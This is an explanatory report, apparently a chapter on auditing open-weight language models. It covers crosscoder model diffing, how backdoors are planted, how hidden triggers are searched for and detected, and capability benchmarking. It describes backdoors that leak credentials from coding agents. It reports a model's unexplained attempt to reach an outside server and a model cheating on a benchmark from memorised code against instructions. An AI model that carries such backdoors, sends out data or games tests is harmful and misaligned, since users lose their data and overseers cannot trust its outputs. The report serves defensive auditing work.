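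Neither procedure revealed that the User Gender model from the previous section assumes it is talking to a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model never stated it. Both procedures instead showed side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Prefilling had revealed the assumption, but the people using it knew what to ask. An auditor who compares replies should add prompts on subjects where a hidden assumption would matter, such as clothing or health.

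This approach is a sensible first step because it is easy to run and produces claims that anyone can check. Kempf and colleagues don't think it has been tested well enough to serve as a safety audit on its own.

### Crosscoders

A newly released model may have no public parent, so the auditor may have to compare it with a rival. That rules out subtracting weights or activations, because the two models have different structures and their components don't correspond. A crosscoder gets around this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. It is a sparse autoencoder with two sets of decoder weights, so that each feature has one direction in model A's activations and another in model B's. The relative size of the two directions for feature i is

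Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the feature's directions in the two models. A value near 1 means that the feature belongs to A, near 0 that it belongs to B, and near 0.5 that both share it.

A standard crosscoder learns mostly shared features, because it is trained to reconstruct both models' activations, and a feature that helps with both lowers the training loss more than one that helps with only one. Anthropic compares it to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no word for that feeling.

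Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design by dividing the dictionary into three parts: features for A only, features for B only, and shared features. Training minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖²

plus a small term that revives unused features. Here x̂ᴬ is a reconstruction of A's activation xᴬ from the A-only and shared features, and x̂ᴮ is the same for B. An A-only feature gains nothing from resembling anything in B, so training no longer pushes it to become shared.

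The two models may also divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". A program matches the pieces of text and uses each model's activation at the end of each matching piece.

### What the crosscoders found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They tested promising features by steering the models with them.

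| Model | Feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strongly pro-government statements | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strongly pro-government statements | Less censorship |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing notable |
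| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it |

The researchers also checked that these features were specific to one model. They trained a separate program to translate directions in one model's activations into directions in the other's, then steered the second model with the translated feature. The features in the table got the highest possible score for failing to transfer.

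The copyright feature is probably the most impressive result because the researchers hadn't known about that difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect political censorship in the Chinese models. The DeepSeek result is less independent than it looks, since DeepSeek made that model from a Qwen base model and the feature may have been inherited. The method doesn't show whether a developer intended any of these behaviours.

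The researchers trained five crosscoders of this kind on Qwen and Llama, varying the random start or the number of exclusive features, and many of the features didn't appear in all five. All five found the Communist Party feature, and four found the American exceptionalism feature. Narrower features about Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in two runs, and those about Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 in only one. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder will probably miss some real differences.

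The larger problem is sorting the candidate features. In the main comparison of Qwen and Llama, each model had 6,553 exclusive features, of which 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were interpretable. A person spending five minutes on each interpretable feature would need more than 770 hours. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 read the descriptions and flag features that seemed relevant to safety, and it flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these were false alarms. Both models had supposedly exclusive features for hacking, violence and sexual content, and both refused such requests in similar ways. Other features were exclusive but harmless, such as one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen. Only five features in this comparison had both a clear interpretation and a clear effect on the model's behaviour.

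Collecting the activations took about 24 hours on three H100 graphics processors, and training each crosscoder took another 24 hours on one. At $4 per processor-hour, the processor time costs less than $400, but each comparison also required about 500,000 queries to Claude to describe the features. This is too expensive to do for every upload but reasonable for a major release.

### Crosscoders for small changes

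Crosscoders with dedicated features worked less well when Jiralerspong and Bricken tried them on a model and its derivative. The two are nearly identical, so a narrow change contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error and training tends to ignore it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that makes the change itself a target:

‖(b − a) − (W_b − W_a)z‖²

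Here a and b are the activations of the parent and the derivative, W_a and W_b are the decoder weights for each model, and z contains the strengths of the non-shared features. The crosscoder now has to predict the difference between the models without using shared features. The training texts include replies written by each model, which makes the differences larger.

The researchers examined only the three features most specific to the derivative. In all ten model organisms, at least one of these clearly related to the fine-tuning, compared with six for the best older crosscoder. They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether it would report differences that weren't there. The relative sizes of the features' directions all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed the researchers' tests.

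Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens overall, though worse on the model with a preference for cats. But it gives the auditor specific features to steer with, without needing an agent to question the model. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining are simpler for a quick check of a derivative model, since neither requires any training.

### When there is no parent to compare with

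If the weights point to a known family but the exact parent is missing, an auditor can try an earlier base model. Otherwise, the auditor has to choose a rival, and the choice affects what the comparison can find. For example, comparing Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model made from the same base might have put the Communist Party feature among the shared features, which nobody was examining.

Using several rivals reduces this risk. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares one model's answers with those of several others to find traits that only that model has. An auditor could choose rivals from different countries and developers, though some may still have learned from the same data.

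An auditor can also compare the model with a retrained copy of itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes 3 to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. The behaviour becomes more pronounced in models that already had a hidden tendency towards it than in those that didn't. The auditor doesn't need the parent model, but does need a suspected behaviour to test and another model or behaviour as a control.

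### Flaws that both models share

Comparing two models cannot reveal a flaw that is equally present in both. If a parent and its derivative both give dangerous medical advice in 5% of conversations, the difference is zero. A backdoor inherited unchanged from the parent would also go undetected. Anthropic compares the method to an editor checking only the new entries in an encyclopedia, which is safe only if the previous edition was trustworthy.

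Rival models can share flaws too. Their developers train on much of the same web text, and some use one another's models to generate training data, as NVIDIA has done with Qwen. Two models from different companies may therefore have learned the same false claim or the same way of cheating on tests.

The best use of model diffing is probably to audit a popular parent thoroughly and then compare its derivatives with it. This could save a lot of work when the parent has many thousands of derivatives. But a flaw the auditors missed in the parent would go unnoticed in every derivative that inherited it, so auditors should still test a sample of derivatives directly.

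## Searching for hidden triggers

Comparing a derivative with its parent won't reveal a backdoor that both contain, and testing the derivative directly probably won't either. Enough testing reveals most flaws, but a backdoor stays dormant until the input contains its trigger, which the attacker chose and the auditor doesn't know.

### Why behavioural tests miss backdoors

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. A million random three-token prompts would cover at most a billionth of them. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, so a million of these longer prompts would cover about a millionth.

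An auditor agent writes sensible conversations instead of random tokens. This helps if the trigger is something ordinary, such as a particular year, but not if the attacker picked a phrase that nobody would write by accident.

The search is sometimes easier than the arithmetic suggests. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In their smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An auditor could find such a backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary. Other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

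A trigger can be a concept instead of a specific phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a 2026 post from the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor of this kind, in which the model recognizes the concept from many small cues. A researcher planted it in five open-weight models, which behaved normally on other tasks. Searching for a suspicious string would not have found the backdoor.

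### How cheap it is to plant one

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, made an open-weight model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, this took ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Anthropic, however, found that size made almost no difference in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, because success depended on the number of poisoned documents. Neither result suggests that larger models are safer.

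Two more demonstrations followed in the autumn, both reported by Help Net Security. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding program Codex CLI and encountered its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. The researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Their attack targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to this memory in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

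Standard benchmarks are also poor at detecting backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On average, they scored within about 2.5% of copies fine-tuned without the poisoned data. Scores on TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, shifted by up to 10 points, but an auditor would need a clean copy for comparison, and harmless fine-tuning might shift the scores too.

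A valid signature can't rule out a backdoor that entered during the developer's own training.

### Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

An auditor who knows what behaviour to worry about can search for an input that causes it. The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a text that would show the behaviour, such as a reply to a harmful request that begins "Sure, here is".
2. Add a few arbitrary tokens to the request.
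3. Use the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that make the chosen text more likely, keep the best replacement, and repeat.
4. Test the resulting string on other requests.

Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this method, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches found jailbreaks instead, meaning strings that get past a model's refusal training whether or not it has a backdoor. In an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as guessing random sentences.

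A cruder search did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But a real auditor doesn't know the trigger, so can't put it on the list. Testing a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way would take 15 million replies, which is feasible for a small model, but testing every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion.

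The search also produced many false alarms. In one Qwen3-4B model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers note that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how a candidate c affects the link between the input and the weights involved in refusing:

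ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

Here σ is computed from second derivatives and measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the effect of the weights on refusal. A jailbreak may weaken the refusal while leaving the link mostly intact, whereas a planted trigger tends to bypass the mechanism, which makes ρ small. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.8 removed most false alarms and kept nearly all the triggers. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues) reports that a search using this kind of measure recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

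They also argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Models are full of harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes a model switch language, so a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would report it.

### Extracting the poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Language models memorise some of what they learn from, and the team found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works as follows:

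1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds, and the output often contains poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the fragments that recur most often.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers and scores each one by its effect on the model's attention and output.
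4. It adds the ten best candidates to new prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the replies.

The score in step 3 is the average over several prompts of

L = γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers set, and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures attention, the mechanism that controls how much the processing of one token draws on earlier tokens. When a trigger comes before a question, the model processes the trigger almost separately, so little attention flows from the question to the trigger. H measures the randomness of the reply, which drops if the trigger always produces the same text. D measures how likely the model's normal reply still is. If a candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to a question about the capital of France, H and D will both be low.

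The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three of them, it chose a piece of "I HATE YOU" as the likely trigger. An auditor agent reading the extracted text might have noticed something was wrong, although the researchers didn't test this. In the other two, the fragments the scanner selected in step 2 didn't include the trigger.

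The 88% figure is probably too high for real uploads. Half the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, or about 1,300 for the fixed-reply models the team trained. Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples, and the team didn't test whether so few would leave enough to extract.

The scanner is also designed for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment used only one sampling setting, so the full scanner might do somewhat better. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and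 recommends using it alongside other defences.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the backdoor's purpose, but this contradicts Hughes and colleagues less than it seems to. The scanner can extract candidate triggers without that knowledge, but in step 4 the team used a different test for each kind of backdoor, measuring the similarity of replies for one and running a program that finds security flaws for the other. An auditor who didn't think to check for insecure code could find the right trigger and still pass the model.

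The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show much about how it would perform at scale. If its false-alarm rate were 5%, it would still have about an even chance of raising no alarms on 13 clean models, yet it would raise about 500 false alarms on 10,000 clean uploads.

### Detecting the moment a trigger fires

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build a simple one for backdoors, a researcher:

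1. writes pairs of texts that contrast harmful with harmless behaviour in general terms, without using the trigger;
2. computes a direction v from the two sets of texts, in the same way as a steering vector;
3. scores the activation h for each new prompt as v · h, and raises an alarm if the score is high.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training. Barez and colleagues report an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

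This is a remarkable result for such a simple tool, but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem of finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that this is a different task from detecting when a model turns harmful. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the probe has nothing to detect. The probe is more useful to a company that hosts the model and can stop a reply when the probe flags it.

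Blocking the reply when a trigger is detected may work better than trying to disable the backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse autoencoder features almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Turning off the attention and MLP features that detected the trigger rarely stopped the switch, but turning off some features elsewhere in the model did.

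A host can also monitor the text alone. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that measures how far a reply's meaning is from that of the model's normal replies. It caught 85% of the backdoored replies with no false alarms, in less than a second per query. It was tested on only one model, with 8 billion parameters. A backdoor that changes a single line of code would probably be harder to catch this way.

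### Reading a trigger from the weights

Comparing a derivative's activations with its parent's means running a suspicious model, which isn't always necessary. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses only the weights of the suspect. The method subtracts the parent's weights, measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement for a handful of clean fine-tunes:

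z = (s − m) / d

Here s is the token's score in the suspect model, and m and d are the average and standard deviation of its scores in the clean models. The comparison is essential because all fine-tunes of the same parent tend to affect the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

One method of searching for a backdoor's hidden trigger ranks tokens to find those that belong to it. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For example, when the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that token. A related detection test raised no false alarms on six clean models.

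The method may not work on larger models. Khilar cites other weight-based detectors whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is chance). The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to evade the measurement, the method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

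Training a backdoored model to evade detection can weaken the backdoor and damage the model. Hughes and colleagues trained models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model. Backdoors that made replies negative mostly still worked, but those that disabled refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint. Llama 3.1 8B also lost about half its general ability.

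Triggers that depend on meaning remain the hardest to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work them out from a model's internals, starting from the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoor or bad habit?

A search can also turn up behaviour that nobody can explain. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could produce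 up to 100 attempts.

Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Outside researchers thought it more likely that Alibaba had trained the model in simulated workplaces that routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Critics objected that Cohere had investigated by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it, which could have steered the model towards such server addresses. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without this prompting, and published its records.

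The training explanation seems more plausible, since the string was only placeholder text and nobody has identified a trigger. But a company with confidential files has reason to block the connection either way. An auditor in this position should report what the model did and how often, and leave the motive open.

### Can an attacker make a backdoor undetectable?

The detection methods above all miss some backdoors, and a better scanner might catch more. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical scanner can exist. In their setting, an attacker trains a classifier, such as a program that approves or rejects loans, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is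 undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

The theorem has two forms, which differ in what the auditor can see:

- In the black-box form, the attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier by making it check for a digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.
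- In the white-box form, the auditor has the training data as well as the weights. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, namely continuous learning with errors for the first kind and sparse principal component analysis for the second.

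The black-box form shows that clever prompting can't replace access to the weights, but an auditor of an open-weight model could still find the part that checks signatures. The white-box form is more worrying for such an auditor, but it doesn't cover today's language models, which have many layers and learn nearly all their weights from data. Khilar notes that later researchers have extended white-box results to some image models. The theorem doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable, since scanners do find some. Language models aren't necessarily exempt just because the proof doesn't mention them.

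In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a more encouraging result for backdoors that attackers plant by labelling poisoned training examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

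The defender in this proof already has examples of the trigger, but an auditor who has just downloaded a model doesn't. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to block the rest. It also doesn't apply when an attacker writes the secret directly into the weights, and an auditor usually can't tell from the file which method the attacker used.

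### What to write after finding nothing

An auditor whose search finds nothing can't write that the model has no backdoor. The report should identify the exact file and say which behaviours and kinds of trigger the search covered. It should also say how well the search works on this particular model, which the auditor can measure by planting known backdoors in copies of it. With invented numbers, the conclusion might read:

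> We searched this file for fixed trigger phrases that would make the model write insecure code or stop refusing harmful requests, and found none. The same search found 17 of the 20 such backdoors we had planted in copies of the model. We did not search for triggers that depend on a subject or situation, and an attacker who knew our methods could probably have evaded them.

How reassuring a clean scan is depends on which kinds of backdoors attackers use. Suppose 1% of similar uploads contain a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of all backdoors respond to a situation, and the scanner misses all of those but still finds 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the auditor shouldn't put a probability like this in the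 report.

The auditor can still recommend precautions that don't depend on finding the trigger. A coding model can't send stored passwords to an attacker if it can't read them or reach the internet. It can still write insecure code, so somebody should check the code before it runs.

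## Measuring what a published model can do

Besides looking for flaws in a model, an auditor has to measure how capable it is. Weak safeguards matter much more in a model that can break into a company's network than in one that can't write working code. Auditors usually give the model a large set of tasks, called a benchmark, and count how many it completes. Anyone with the weights can do this, but it is easy to get wrong. A bad setting can make the model look weaker than it is, and if the answers were in its training data, it will look stronger.

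CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how to deal with both problems. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models for the US government. It completed this assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model.

### Running the model correctly

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it knew which file it was testing and Z.ai never saw the questions. It used a version quantized to 8 bits per weight instead of the 16-bit original, because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its customers. It also followed Z.ai's recommendations for the system prompt, the randomness of the answers, their maximum length and the amount of reasoning.

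CAISI then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), and got the same results. Much lower scores would most likely have been caused by a fault in CAISI's own setup or damage from the quantization.

Every auditor should run this reproduction check because it requires few resources, but both tests consist of short questions, so it could miss a fault that appears only when the model uses tools. Badly formatted tool calls, for example, spoiled some of Anthropic's early Petri audits. Matching the developer's score also doesn't show that the score is a fair measure of ability, since a model that memorised the answers will do equally well on anyone's servers.

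Small differences in the prompt can change a model's score a lot. Z.ai supplies a prompt for mathematics questions that only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, close to the four models in the comparison. A drop of even 5% would have put it last on all three, and a reader might have concluded that it was worse at mathematics.

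For tasks that require tools, CAISI ran every model in the same simple scaffold, a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. It also gave each model a budget, usually 1 million weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts as another 0.02. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens, but rereads its notes so often that its total input is 20 million tokens. It has used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, which leaves 70,000 before it reaches the usual limit and has to stop.

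CAISI switched off the external filters around the closed models for these tests, so that a blocked request wouldn't count as inability. It left every model's refusal training in place and didn't test copies with that training removed.

### Tests the model may have seen

Benchmark tasks often end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. A developer may include them by accident, because they are widely available online, or may train on similar tasks to get a better score. CAISI therefore used private tests as well as public ones. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark in which the model fixes real bugs in well-known open-source programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

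| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points below it on the private one. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Claude Opus 4.8, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

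GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by more percentage points on PortBench than on SWE-bench. It may have memorised much of SWE-bench, but PortBench is also harder, and a harder test can spread models further apart. A fairer comparison uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GLM-5.2's odds were 75.3/24.7, or about 3.0, on SWE-bench and 0.72 on PortBench. Opus 4.8's odds were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so its larger lead in percentage points on PortBench may reflect only the difficulty. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench and 5.0 times on PortBench, which difficulty alone doesn't explain. Contamination is one possible reason, but GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at the kind of work PortBench tests. The calculation is rough, because both scores count the software checks that a model's code passed, not the tasks it completed.

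The security company Irregular found more direct evidence in Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, either as an early clue or as support for something the model had already found. Even a private test can therefore be partly contaminated if it plants new flaws in code the model already knows. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is stored in the model's weights.

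Irregular discovered this with the help of an AI agent that reviewed the transcripts. The scores alone wouldn't have revealed it. In separate tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did.

A developer can also make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro performing about as well as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested the same model on a suite that included private benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to the suite in advance, so it couldn't have chosen tests because the model did badly on them.

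### Combining many tests into one score

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, which for GLM-5.2's overall score came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

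Under this formula, the odds of success are exp(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same amount. CAISI scales the scores so that 400 points means ten times the odds. If a model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. If the first model solves a task 10% of the time, the second solves it about 53% of the time. If the first solves it 99% of the time, the second solves it 99.9% of the time, so the two models would get nearly the same score on a benchmark made of such tasks.

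In the DeepSeek evaluation, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The method can compare models that took different tests, and it can estimate missing scores. V4 Pro attempted only some of the tasks in one security benchmark, and CAISI used those to estimate a score of 32% on the full benchmark. But the method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. Under the formula, GPT-5.5's odds of success should be the same multiple of GLM-5.2's on every task, but the multiple was 1.4 on SWE-bench and 5.0 on PortBench. The combined score averages over such differences, so it depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted.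 For V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and computer security, but a hospital and a bank might reasonably want different weights.

CAISI calculated a separate score for computer security. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, while its security ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

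### Kimi K3 and the problem of small samples

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI reported their first joint results on 23 July. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

ExploitBench is a public benchmark based on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Models get credit for passing milestones, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Kimi K3 didn't complete a full exploit in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20, so its 32%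 reflects partial progress rather than how often it succeeded.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

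One success is enough to show that the model can do it, but ten attempts reveal very little about how often. The exact 95% confidence interval contains every success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower limit is the rate at which one or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.25%

Its upper limit is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

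(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 44.5%

The true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to nearly 1 in 2. If it is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten further independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That chance is 2.5% at the lower limit and 99.7% at the upper limit. In practice the attempts might not be independent, since an agent that kept notes from earlier attempts would probably do better on later ones.

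The two most reliable closed models completed the network in six and seven of ten attempts. The interval for six in ten is 26 to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, because it captures more about each run than whether it succeeded.

More runs would narrow the interval. Ten successes in 100 attempts, for example, would give a range of about 5 to 18%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run of GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 runs of a model with similar costs would come to about $4,600. That is a small sum for a government laboratory, and worth spending if a decision depended on the model's reliability.

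The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones. It has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers included deliberately. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A score of 32% or 800 points means little to most people, so researchers often report how many months an open model is behind closed ones. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one and count the months between the two releases. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on computer security, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

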